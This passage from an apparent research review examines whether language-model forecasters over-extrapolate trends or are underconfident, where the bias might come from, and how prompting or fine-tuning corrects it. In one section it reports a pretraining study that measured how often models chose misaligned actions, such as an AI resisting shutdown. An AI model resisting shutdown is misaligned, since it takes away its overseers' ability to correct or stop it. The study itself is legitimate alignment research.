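FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* uses the New York election as evidence of underconfidence too. The agent multiplied the 1.1 million primary ballots by 1.22, the usual ratio of general-election to primary turnout, and got 1.34 million, which is above the threshold. It then dismissed the ratio as unstable and gave a 25% chance that turnout would exceed the threshold. Because 1.34 million is only 3% above the threshold, the calculation supported a forecast somewhat above 50%, but not near-certainty.

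In two other cases, the agent described how an event could happen and then gave it a low probability. It noted that the UN Security Council could pass a Gaza ceasefire resolution without an American veto if the United States sponsored a resolution backing its own peace plan. It gave this an 8% chance, and the Council adopted such a resolution on 17 November. The agent also noted that rising tension between the United States and Venezuela creates pressure for diplomacy, but gave a 10% chance that either government would confirm direct contact. President Trump called Nicolás Maduro on 21 November.

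Identifying a route to an outcome doesn't make it likely, and events with a probability of 8% or 10% sometimes happen. The election is stronger evidence because the agent's own calculation pointed the other way. FutureSearch also includes the peso in this group, but it is a poor example of caution because the forecast gave an 85% probability to an event that never happened.

Caution can go together with extrapolation, because an agent that abandons its own analysis usually falls back on what has happened before, as it did with New York's turnout. But FutureSearch's more accurate agent, which combines several methods, shows little sign of a general tendency to expect that nothing will happen. Its forecasts on BTF-2 averaged 29.2%, and FutureSearch reports that 27.3% of the questions resolved Yes. Errors in opposite directions could still cancel out in that average.

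### Why the worst forecasts cannot give a rate

Reviewers found a serious error in 24 of 130 forecasts, but this 18% rate doesn't apply to all 1,417 forecasts. Liptay and colleagues chose about 5% of the questions because the agent's score was worst there, and about 5% because it did worst compared with the more accurate agent. Across all the forecasts, at least 1.7% contained a serious error. These errors were repeatable, because the reviewers kept only those that appeared in two separate runs. They didn't examine forecasts that turned out well, some of which may have relied on the same faulty reasoning and been right by luck.

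Reviewing only the worst forecasts also distorts the kinds of error that reviewers find. Suppose a pattern holds in 90 of 100 questions. One forecaster correctly says 90% on every question, another trusts the pattern too much and says 95%, and a third trusts it too little and says 80%. All three get their worst scores on the same ten questions, where the pattern broke. Someone who read only those ten would conclude that all three trusted the pattern too much. But across all 100 questions, the forecaster who says 80% has the worst average Brier score, at 0.100, compared with 0.093 for the one who says 95% and 0.090 for the one who says 90%.

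The same problem affects FutureSearch's remark that agents rely on outdated patterns more often than they rely too little on patterns that still hold. FutureSearch formed this impression by reviewing failures. The second mistake makes forecasts slightly worse on many questions, but seldom makes one bad enough for anyone to review.

The review also covers only one model, from early 2026. FutureSearch reports that Claude Opus 5 scored better (0.120) than the older Claude Opus 4.8 (0.132) on its next question set, BTF-3. Newer agents may make fewer of these errors, but we can't tell from overall scores which errors have become rarer.

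### Comparing broken patterns with unbroken ones

A fair test begins with questions that have a clear pattern behind them, selected without looking at the outcomes. The researcher records the probability that the agent gives to the pattern continuing, and includes both the questions where it broke and those where it held. The bias is then

average forecast of continuation − share of patterns that continued

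Suppose 80 patterns hold and 20 break, and two agents forecast all 100.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast where the pattern held | 90% | 80% |
| Average forecast where it broke | 85% | 60% |
| Average forecast overall | 89% | 76% |
| Bias, in percentage points | +9 | −4 |

Because patterns usually hold, almost any sensible forecaster will make much larger errors where one breaks. Both agents do, and this doesn't prove that either is biased. Only Agent A expects too much continuation. It is also worse at recognising a break in advance, since its forecasts are only 5 points lower where the pattern broke than where it held, compared with 20 points for Agent B. With 100 questions, luck typically shifts the share of patterns that hold by about 4 points, so the test would probably detect Agent A's bias but could not establish Agent B's.

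The published BTF-2 data include the outcomes and the more accurate agent's forecasts, so the main work would be labelling the patterns. FutureSearch says that extrapolating a historical trend is enough to answer very few of its questions, so patterns may break more often in BTF-2 than in everyday forecasting.

The test needs probabilities, because a single best guess can look biased when it is not. *HouseholdBench* (2026) reports that three leading models predict the most common outcome, usually no change, more often than it occurs. GPT-6 Astra predicted that outcome in every case on five of nine tasks. The gap was largest when the models predicted whether unemployed people would still be unemployed the next month. If 70% of them will be, and nothing in any individual's record makes finding work more likely than not, an unbiased forecaster's best single guess for every person is "still unemployed",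 even though that guess would be right only 70% of the time.

The closest thing to a fair test is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026). Models read written reports about simulated worlds in a strategy game and forecast quantities such as a country's territory and treasury. The test counted all the worlds, whether or not growth continued, and territory, population and the number of cities each declined in 35% to 48% of them. More capable models were more accurate on the nearest forecasts (a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy) but tended to be less accurate on the most distant ones (−0.42).

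The models gave a range of possible values for each forecast. More capable models raised their high estimates to follow the growth but changed their low estimates little. When growth stopped, the high estimates were far above the outcome.

In simulated epidemics where cases grew exponentially and then fell after a public-health intervention, more capable models did worse (−0.62). They did better (0.61) when a series grew in a straight line before a similar drop. The worse performance therefore depends on both a sudden drop and the accelerating growth before it, which more capable models are presumably better at detecting and extending.

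Merrill and colleagues found the same reversal in 1,339 real measles seasons, not selected by severity, from American states and territories between 1928 and 1962. The correlation was 0.64 two weeks ahead and −0.41 twenty weeks ahead. Adding a sentence that identified the numbers as communicable disease data largely removed the reversal at twenty weeks. Every measles season eventually peaks, so the data include no series that keeps growing for comparison. The correlations also compare models only with one another, so they do not measure how far any model was from the best possible forecast.

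For house prices, hyperinflation and COVID-19, the researchers chose episodes in which the trend had already broken, and they acknowledge that these episodes cannot show how often models fail. One hyperinflation case, a forecast of Brazilian prices for the late 1980s, closely resembles the EU sanctions forecast. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices, then continued, "But following the trend...", and gave central forecasts that were about seven million times too high.

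Yes-or-no questions about the same game worlds gave the opposite result, with more capable models forecasting better (0.45). These questions are only about whether a value will pass a threshold, so a model that overestimates growth tenfold scores no worse than one that overestimates it twofold. Most tests of event forecasting use such questions and would miss the error.

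## Whether training on human text passes the bias on

People extrapolate trends too far, and in some tests language models do too. The obvious explanation is that the models learned this from human writing, and many researchers assume they did. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, starts from the premise that human writing is full of cognitive biases that models may pick up, but its experiments do not test that premise.

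Gao and colleagues make the fullest case for inheritance. Their argument has four steps:

1. The text that models learn from contains many judgments that carry trends too far.
2. Learning to predict the next word of that text teaches a model to make such judgments itself.
3. Post-training leaves the habit in place or strengthens it.
4. The habit then shapes the model's forecasts, even when the prompt contains nothing but numbers.

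If any step fails, the bias must have some other source.

### Extrapolation in the training text

The training text certainly contains some extrapolation. The investment newsletters in Greenwood and Shleifer's surveys became more optimistic after prices rose, and there is a lot of similar writing online. But Gao and colleagues don't count how often financial text extrapolates too far, and some of it describes reversals instead. Chen and colleagues note in their September 2024 draft that a 1990 paper on short-term reversals in share prices had close to 4,000 citations, so GPT-4o might have learned to expect reversals.

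Training text contains records as well as opinions. When a model learns to predict the next figure in a table of share prices or inflation rates, the correct answer is what happened, whatever people expected at the time. The model should therefore learn from these tables how far trends in real data continue, even though it may learn to over-extrapolate from commentary.

Even text that warns about a bias might pass it on to a model. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The research treats this tendency as a bias, but the models' choices between gambles were more loss-averse after a summary of a paper that reported strong loss aversion than after one that reported little. However, the models were told to answer using only the information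 provided, which is close to asking them to behave like the people in the paper.

Another of their experiments avoids that problem. The models read in the prompt that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value and that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That choice reveals no liking for Tenits, because 12 Tenits are worth more than 11 Tanas, but the models favoured Tenits afterwards. The prompt also included the statement that people "tend to treat them differently", which may have suggested a real preference. Both experiments make it plausible that a model could learn a bias from a description of it, but the descriptions were in the prompt, and training may work differently.

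### From predicting text to sharing its habits

A model can learn to predict what a trend-chaser would write without chasing trends in its own forecasts. It also learns to predict what sceptics write, and the prompt affects which of the two it sounds like. Showing that training on human text passes the bias on therefore requires evidence that pretraining text changes what a model does by default.

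The best evidence comes from a study of AI behavior rather than forecasting. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They then gave each model situations and asked it to choose between an acceptable action and a "misaligned" one, such as an AI resisting shutdown. The table shows the share of misaligned choices on two sets of questions. The documents added to the training text described situations like those in the first set but not those in the second.

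| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The added stories made up only about 1% of the training text. Tice and colleagues showed that pretraining text can change a model's behaviour as well as its knowledge. They also showed that naturally occurring text has this effect, since removing it changed the model's behaviour.

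That result is only weak evidence about extrapolation. The stories described an AI making a choice, and the test asked an AI to make a similar one. An article predicting that a rally will last is much less like a request to continue a list of 40 unlabelled numbers.

Examining a model's internal activity doesn't settle the question either. Huang and colleagues recorded this activity as models processed prompts that encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut, and a simple classifier could tell the two kinds of prompt apart 97.8% of the time. They conclude that models represent biases in an identifiable way. But the prompts gave different instructions, for example that earlier examples do or do not reliably predict future performance, so the classifier may have detected the instruction rather than a bias. Even if it did detect a bias, that would not show whether the bias came from human text.

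### Pretraining or post-training

Early evidence pointed to post-training as a source of bias. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested models for three biases in decision-making and reasoning, and found that they were stronger in models trained to follow instructions. But post-training might have either created these biases or brought out tendencies the models already had.

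Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining from those of instruction training. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had used different datasets to train them to follow instructions. They trained each model on both datasets, three times per dataset with different random settings, and scored the results on 32 biases, including anchoring, framing and status quo bias. If the instruction data cause the biases, models that share a dataset should have similar scores, whereas if pretraining causes them, the similar scores should be among models that share a pretrained base.

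The pretrained base affected the models' bias scores more than the instruction dataset did. Models with the same base had scores about 11% closer together than models with different bases, while sharing an instruction dataset made scores only about 4% closer. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned. Random settings also affected the scores, though averaging over three runs recovered much of each model's usual pattern.

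An 11% difference is a modest one, and the individual scores show that post-training matters too. One test measured whether a model accepts a valid argument more readily when its conclusion is believable. On a scale from −1 to 1, T5 scored −0.03 before instruction training and 0.50 after it, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. Neither had a noticeable bias beforehand. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the datasets, most versions of each model still moved in that model's usual direction. Pretraining seems to have determined the direction, but the bias became visible only after post-training. (A pretrained model often answers questions poorly, which can hide a bias as well.)

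More importantly, a bias that comes from pretraining need not come from human judgments. OLMo and T5 differ in size, design and training text, and any of these could explain why their biases differ. Itzhak and colleagues did not pretrain any models because of the cost, so they could not vary the text alone. They also did not test forecasts from a number series.

Tice and colleagues varied only the training text, and its effects partly survived post-training. They gave all four models the same post-training and then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained with added stories of good behaviour made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on stories of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one, so post-training had reversed the effect of those stories. A habit learned in pretraining may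 therefore not reach the finished model intact.

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) suggests a similar mixture of causes for political leanings in models' economic reasoning. The leanings may begin in pretraining and then be strengthened or weakened by each company's post-training. For extrapolation, Gao and colleagues argue that post-training changes a model's tone but not its beliefs about data. This claim and their suspicion about raters are both reasonable, but they didn't check either by testing a model before and after post-training.

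### Forecasts from bare numbers

The best direct evidence supports half of the last step, namely that the tendency to extrapolate is already in the model. Chen and colleagues thought that a prompt containing only numbers might put GPT-4o in a "less behavioral, more mathematical context", but it still extrapolated strongly. The prompt contained no commentary that could have caused this.

Gao and colleagues similarly argue that the bias must be in the model's parameters because instructions to be rational barely change it. That would rule out the prompt as the source but leave open every explanation based on training, since the parameters contain all of the model's tendencies, including any that no human writer had.

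Agreement between models is equally inconclusive. In their 2024 draft, Chen and colleagues took the close match between Claude's and GPT-4o's market forecasts as a sign that both reflected "the same underlying human behavior". Two programs that each predicted a rise whenever recent returns were good would also agree closely, even if neither had been trained on human text.

GPT-4o's optimism about stocks may come partly from economics textbooks rather than from human bias. It almost never forecast a negative return, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it had absorbed the principle that expected returns should not be negative.

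### Other explanations

At least four other causes could produce forecasts that follow trends too closely. The table gives a result that would support each explanation.

| Explanation | Supporting result |
|---|---|
| Human judgments in the training text | The bias shrinks if developers remove such judgments before pretraining |
| A general tendency to continue sequences | Models trained only on numbers have the same bias |
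| Experience that most economic series persist | The bias shrinks when the model gets a longer history |
| Extra weight on the end of the prompt | Listing the newest value first shifts weight to the oldest |
| Raters' preferences | The bias is weaker before post-training |

The tendency to continue sequences is the most serious rival explanation, because pretraining teaches models to continue sequences. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 and Llama 2 number series written out as digits, with no description, and had them produce the next digits. The forecasts were about as good as those of programs built and trained for forecasting. Gruver and colleagues attribute this to the models assigning higher probability to simple and repetitive sequences, which suits data with regular cycles. The same tendency would make forecasts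 worse for a series of independent values, where the latest value doesn't help predict the next.

Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, seem to provide the missing evidence from models trained only on numbers. They gave series of 200 values to Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM-2.5, asked for the next 200, and concluded that both models overestimate persistence. That would mean a model can acquire the bias without training on human opinions.

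But their measure doesn't support this conclusion. They calculated persistence from how closely each forecast value resembled the one before it. In the displayed examples, the forecasts were almost flat lines near zero whenever the true ρ was below 0.98. These series averaged zero, so zero was close to the right forecast for nearly all of the 200 periods. Neighbouring points on a smooth line are similar, so even a good forecast gets a high persistence score. An extrapolator's forecasts would have stayed near the latest value instead of returning to the average. And in series with a steady upward or downward drift, TimesFM-2.5 continued the drift too weakly.

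A more flattering explanation is that forecasters draw on their experience of real data. Prices, output and employment are usually close to their previous values, so a forecaster might sensibly assume that an unfamiliar series persists too. Suppose the forecaster's initial estimate of ρ is 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the true ρ is 0. Combining that estimate with 40 values from the series would typically give an estimate of about 0.35, and with 400 values about 0.05. In an experiment with 40 values, this forecaster would seem to overreact, most strongly when ρ is low, but the same approach would work well on typical economic data.

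This explanation fits some of the results on artificial series but not GPT-4o's stock forecasts. Even a forecaster who firmly believes in persistence should adjust when the data zigzag, and GPT-4o hardly did. Relabelling the returns as cash flows should also have changed the forecasts if the model had been relying on patterns learned from real series, but it made almost no difference.

Models might instead give recent data more weight because of its position in the prompt. *Time Series Forecasting with LLMs* (2024) found that changes near the end of a series affected models' forecasts more than changes elsewhere. A good forecaster of a persistent series would show the same sensitivity, so this alone is not evidence of a fault. But GPT-4o's heavy weight on the latest week largely disappeared when it received charts, which have no last line of text. Nobody seems to have tried the simplest test,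 listing the same dated returns with the newest first.

Gruver and colleagues found that GPT-4 was worse than GPT-3 at judging the uncertainty in a number series, probably because of training on human feedback. Bini and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that such feedback makes models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power make their beliefs more rational. Extrapolation bias is an error of belief, so on their account human feedback is not its main cause.

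### Shared errors on world events

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) makes the most direct claim that models inherit human biases when they forecast events. Spiro collected 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability from the question and its background text alone. Spiro then ran three studies to test whether the models make the same errors as one another, whether people have begun to copy them, and whether the models' errors resemble people's.

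In the first study, Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome. The correlations between the three models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with a mean of 0.77. The mean was 0.78 on the 414 questions that remained after Spiro removed those whose answers the models had probably memorised. All three models overestimated the probability of Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro concludes that they act like a single forecaster with noise added.

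The correlation is much less striking than it looks, because every error contains the same outcome. If two forecasters make random guesses that have nothing to do with each other or with events, the correlation between their errors is

Var(outcome)/[Var(outcome) + Var(guess)]

If two forecasters guess independently, with guesses spread evenly between 0 and 1, each one's guesses have a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. If 30% of the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the correlation between the two forecasters' errors is 0.21/(0.21 + 0.083), or about 0.72. The correlation is between 0.66 and 0.75 for any share of Yes outcomes from 20% to 50%. The models' 0.77 is barely higher. Two forecasters who always say 50% have an error correlation of exactly 1, even if 50% is the right probability every time.

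Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but the human figures come from other research on different questions. A fairer test would compare the models' forecasts with one another, and individual people's forecasts with one another, separately for events that happened and events that did not.

The second study looked for influence in the opposite direction, from models to people. For 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Spiro compared the Metaculus community's forecast before the launch with its forecast about three months later. The community's forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' answers (a correlation of 0.20). Once Spiro controlled for movement towards the eventual outcome, the models had no clear effect (p = 0.36).

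Part of the original correlation may also be an artefact. Spiro calculated both the community's movement and its distance from the models by subtracting the same early forecast, so both rise if that forecast was too low by chance. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and three months was a short time for people to adopt a new tool.

Only the third study is relevant to whether models inherit human biases. Spiro sorted questions into five subjects and calculated the average error in each. A positive figure means that forecasters, on average, gave Yes too high a probability.

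| Subject | Models | People, before ChatGPT | People, after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | +0.08 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Geopolitics | +0.07 | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| Health | +0.12 | −0.02 | +0.17 |
| Society | +0.17 | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Technology | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.08 |

The models' errors correlated at 0.87 with people's errors from before ChatGPT. People could not have copied the models then, so Spiro infers that the models inherited the errors from human text. The correlation with people's later errors was −0.28.

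The correlation of 0.87 is based on five pairs of numbers, and its p-value is 0.053. It also depends heavily on technology, which had only 16 questions in the earlier period. Without technology, the correlation across the other four subjects falls to 0.55.

Shared outcomes are a problem here too, because the model and human averages come largely from the same questions. If events like those in the technology group normally happen 30% of the time, chance alone will typically shift the share that happen in a set of 16 questions by about 11 percentage points. When unusually few happen, both people and models seem to have overestimated the odds, even if neither is biased.

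The reversal after ChatGPT is also difficult to interpret. Spiro suggests that forecasters may have learned to correct for the models' mistakes, or that the questions changed, but the difference between the periods could easily be due to chance (p = 0.92). The models also answered in 2025, so they may have reproduced the Metaculus forecasts from their training text.

A high probability of Yes is also not the same as extrapolation. If the question is whether a long-standing policy will end, it means expecting too much change. Spiro's data could help test for extrapolation if someone labelled each question with the answer its recent history suggested. Without those labels, the data are weak evidence that models share people's errors about some subjects, and hardly any evidence that models inherited a tendency to follow trends.

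### Bias from training and bias from reading

A model that reads slanted news can give a slanted forecast even if its training was balanced. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effects of news and training separately. They used 111 Polymarket questions about Ukraine from January 2025 to January 2026, 65 of them about whether one side would capture or control a place by a given date. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini forecast the market price up to a week ahead.

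Each model answered with varying amounts of information. The minimum was an overview of the market and recent prices. The fullest English version added news articles, a price chart, a map of the war and traders' comments. Since the model stays the same, any change in its forecasts must come from the information it was given. The table shows by how many percentage points, on average, forecasts of the price a week ahead were too high.

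| Model | Without news | Added by English material |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Average | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Khandoga and colleagues attribute the 2.0 points to training and the 1.4 points to reading. Adding Ukrainian military sources to the English material lowered the total from 3.4 to 3.2 points. The two Gemini models share training data, yet the English material affected Pro about five times as much as Flash, so the effect of reading also depends on how a model processes the text.

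The 1.4 points are good evidence that reading had an effect, though news was only part of the added material. The 2.0 points are weaker evidence that training had one. Only three of the 65 places changed hands as the questions described, and market prices were 3.5 points too high on average, so prices must generally have fallen as deadlines approached. If a price falls from 10% to 7% over a week, a model that repeats the 10% it was shown will be 3 points too high, even if it has no bias towards either side in the war. Consistent with this, the models' error without news grew from about zero six hours ahead to 2.0 points seven days ahead. The models may have learned from English text to overestimate Russia's chances, as Khandoga and colleagues believe, or they may have predicted that prices would stay where they were, which would itself be a form of extrapolation.

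A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, served as a control because its training data included the outcomes. Its error without news was only 0.35 points. When English material raised its forecast, the change was wrong 72% of the time, compared with 64% to 72% for the other models. Khandoga and colleagues conclude that the text causes these errors whether or not the model was trained on the outcomes. They compare these figures with 50%, but the right baseline is the share of prices that fell, because when most prices are falling, increases in the forecast will usually be wrong whatever prompts them.

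The market price is also an imperfect reference. Khandoga and colleagues describe the models as less biased than the market, comparing the models' 2.0 points with the market's 3.5. But they measure the models' bias from the market price and the market's bias from actual outcomes. A forecast 2 points above a price that is 3.5 points too high is about 5.5 points too high.

Their design is still the right way to separate the two sources. The same separation is needed for GPT-3.5's forecasts from headlines, but not for GPT-4o's forecasts from returns alone.

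### Evidence against simple copying

Language models' extrapolation errors often differ in detail from people's, which suggests that the models don't copy human extrapolation. GPT-4o relied on the latest week even more than people did and took less account of how persistent a series was. Unlike people, it also reacted more to recent gains than to recent losses.

The inheritance theory also doesn't easily explain why larger models forecast the next value more rationally than small ones in Bini and colleagues' tests. Larger models are better at predicting human text, so they should be better at reproducing human errors. Perhaps they also learn more statistics, and that knowledge overrides the bias. But adding this explanation makes the theory hard to disprove, since both biased and unbiased models would then fit it.

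The main difficulty for the idea that models learn trend-chasing from human text is that they are least inclined to follow trends where human commentary should influence them most. In *Your AI, Not Your View*, models that read arguments for and against a stock favoured the contrarian side. Trend-chasing learned from articles and forums should appear in this setting, but it appears most clearly when models are given tables of figures. Similarly, Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models did worse at long range, but that telling models the data described a disease largely removed this pattern. Knowledge of epidemics learned from human writing seems to have restrained the extrapolation.

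Models could still inherit the bias from human text. A model could learn a crude version of a human habit and apply it more rigidly than people do, and different parts of its training text could shape how it handles words and how it handles numbers. But a general tendency to continue sequences explains the evidence at least as well. That tendency is the more likely main cause when models forecast from bare numbers, because it explains why labels matter so little. When models forecast from news, human judgments probably matter more, through both training and the articles in the prompt.

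### Experiments that would decide

The easiest useful experiment would be to give Chronos-2 the task that Afrouzi and colleagues gave people and calculate its perceived persistence (the ρ implied by its forecasts), which Jander and colleagues did not measure. Jander and colleagues report that Chronos-2's developers also trained a version only on computer-generated series, and that it performed almost as well as the main one. If that version's forecasts implied a ρ of 0.45 when the true value was 0, as people's do, the bias would not require training on human text. If it forecast correctly, human text would remain a possible cause, as would other differences between a language model and a forecasting program.

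Another inexpensive test would present the same sequence under different labels. People tend to expect a run of reds at roulette to end, but a run of good results from a fund manager to continue. A model that had inherited both habits would forecast a reversal for roulette and a continuation for the fund manager, while a model that merely continues sequences would give the same forecast for both. Researchers would need to use new sequences and ask for probabilities, because many models can reproduce the textbook answer about roulette.

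Researchers could test the role of post-training by repeating the dataset swap by Itzhak and colleagues and adding extrapolation from number series to the list of biases. They would also need to test each model before post-training, in a format a pretrained model can handle, such as a plain list of numbers to continue.

The decisive experiment would follow Tice and colleagues and change the pretraining text itself. It would need four models that were identical except for their text:

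| | Number tables kept | Number tables removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecasts and market commentary kept** | Model A | Model B |
| **Forecasts and market commentary removed** | Model C | Model D |

If human judgments cause the bias, C should extrapolate less than A, and D less than B. If training on persistent data causes it, removing the tables, rather than the judgments, should reduce extrapolation. If all four models extrapolate equally, the cause is probably something more general about learning to continue text.

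Each model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end Nvidia chip, so the four would need about 80,000. They found that changing only the last tenth of pretraining produced most of the effect, which suggests that the experiment could start from an existing model and use less computing. But this would work better for adding text than for removing it, since the existing model would already have learned from market commentary. Adding thousands of articles that predict recent trends will continue could show that such text can cause the bias, but not that ordinary training text did.

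Removing the right text would also be difficult. Tice and colleagues could find most discussion of AI with a list of terms, but extrapolative forecasts are harder to find because they use the same words as sensible ones. Whether "growth will continue" goes too far depends on the series it describes. Removing all forecasts and market commentary, as in the table, would avoid that judgment but would also remove warnings against chasing trends.

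Existing models trained only on text up to a given date offer a partial substitute. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens. Their instruction data also come from documents from the matching period. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes similar models, including one whose training text ends in 1999, near the peak of the technology stock boom.

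Researchers could give all these models the same artificial series and see whether those trained on text from optimistic periods extrapolate more. A difference would suggest that the text matters, but it could come from the rising prices recorded in the text as easily as from the writers' enthusiasm. Finding no difference would not rule out human text as a source of the bias, since writers in every period may extrapolate to much the same extent. Models this small may also handle numbers so poorly that noise hides whatever they have learned about trends.

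## Ways to correct the bias

To reduce the bias, a user can change the prompt, the model's parameters, or the model's answer. Changing the prompt takes the least effort.

### Better prompts

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o forecast the direction of the American stock market and tried four additions to the prompt. Three were instructions to think step by step, to consider a suitable model for the data, and to avoid human biases. GPT-4o wrote the fourth itself, based on Greenwood and Shleifer's findings. That addition included a warning that investors often expect recent trends to continue, and a question about whether the latest returns looked likely to reverse or persist.

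That last prompt reduced the weight on the latest month the most, from 9.17 to 6.21, or by about 30%. The instruction to consider a suitable model reduced it to 7.61, and general advice about avoiding biases had little effect. A smaller weight doesn't guarantee better forecasts, since a model that answered at random would have a weight of zero.

Step-by-step reasoning may do little to correct the bias because the model's answer is often fixed before the reasoning begins. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a model trained for forecasting gave the same answer with and without reasoning on 67% of questions about events. Reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

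Bini and colleagues told twelve models to answer as "a rational investor" who follows expected utility theory. This raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and by 3.3 points on questions about beliefs, though the gain on beliefs was only weakly significant. Expected utility is a theory of how to choose between gambles, so there was little reason to expect the instruction to improve forecasts.

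Longer guidance was no better. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility didn't help on three questions about risk. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on human errors, with an instruction to avoid them, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points. The models may have imitated the behaviour in the summary, as models did in Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments. The summary that helped GPT-4o also described a human error, but it then suggested a specific alternative, that the trend might reverse.

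Gao and colleagues tested a warning that defined extrapolation bias and told Qwen3-32B to avoid it. In the stock test, the warning cut the weight the model put on the latest month from 0.394 to 0.234. But a forecast 1 point higher still went with an actual return about 0.1 points lower. Telling the model instead that it was a sophisticated rational investor raised the weight slightly, from 0.394 to 0.430.

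In tests on artificial series, the warning halved the coefficient from regressing forecast errors on forecast revisions when ρ was 0.8, but barely changed it when ρ was 0. The table compares these results with those of a forecaster who always repeats the latest value.

| True persistence | Qwen3-32B with the warning | Latest value repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.44 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | −0.34 | −0.40 |
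| 0.4 | −0.29 | −0.30 |
| 0.6 | −0.22 | −0.20 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| 1 | −0.15 | 0 |

The two columns are close except at ρ = 1. The task was to forecast the change from the latest value, so a model warned about trends may forecast a change near zero, which amounts to repeating the latest value. When ρ is below 1, that only replaces one kind of extrapolation with another.

### Fine-tuning on rational forecasts

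Gao and colleagues got much larger effects by training the model further. They set aside the test prompts and built separate training examples, each pairing a prompt of the same form with the answer a rational forecaster would give. They knew that answer exactly for the artificial series. They used 128 new series for each of the six values of ρ, which gave about 30,000 examples.

Retraining all 32 billion parameters would have been expensive and might have damaged the model's other abilities. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. A layer of the network multiplies its input x by a large matrix of parameters, W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

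output = Wx + BAx

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. If B has 5,000 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 5,000 columns, A and B together contain 160,000, less than 1% as many. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before, and training adjusts only A and B. Gao and colleagues checked the forecasts on a third set of data, the validation set, and stopped training when the forecasts no longer improved. The procedure cost a few hundred dollars.

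On the test series, the error-on-revision coefficient became statistically insignificant at every value of ρ, with estimates between −0.073 and −0.003. Noise alone can make this coefficient negative, so the spread of the forecasts is better evidence of improvement. The table compares the standard deviation of the forecasts for the next value with that of a forecaster who knows ρ.

| True persistence | Rational forecaster | Qwen3-32B before | Qwen3-32B after |
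|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.4 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.6 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 |

After training, the forecasts varied about as much as they should at each value of ρ. The model seems to have learned to judge persistence from the 40 past values rather than just follow a single rule such as "react less". At ρ = 0, training reduced the average squared error added by needless variation from about 357 to about 16.

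The forecasts two periods ahead improved less. At ρ = 0 they should always be 0, but they averaged 6.0, with a standard deviation of 12.1. These poor forecasts help explain why the coefficient is insignificant, because they increase the variance of the revisions, which is the coefficient's denominator. If they had been as steady as the forecasts for the next value, the small remaining noise in both would have produced a coefficient of about −0.5 again.

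The test series were new, but they came from the same six processes as the training series, all with an average of zero and shocks of the same size. The experiment doesn't show how the model would handle a series with a different average or a steady upward drift.

### Better forecasts or one new rule?

For stocks, nobody knows the rational forecast, so Gao and colleagues used the next month's actual return as the target answer. They trained the model on returns from 2001 to 2011, used 2012 to 2015 for validation, and tested on 2016 to 2024. Training changed the weight on the latest month from 0.394 to −0.120.

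The retrained model's weight is closer to the right value but overshoots it. In the test period, actual returns had a weight of −0.048 on the previous month, which was only weakly significant, so the original model's weight was about 0.44 too high and the retrained model's about 0.07 too low. The overshoot may have occurred because the reversal was stronger in the training years, which included the 2008 crash.

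Training also made the model too optimistic. It forecast average returns of 2.9% a month, while actual returns and the original model's forecasts both averaged 1.1%. Compounded over a year, these rates give gains of about 41% and 14%.

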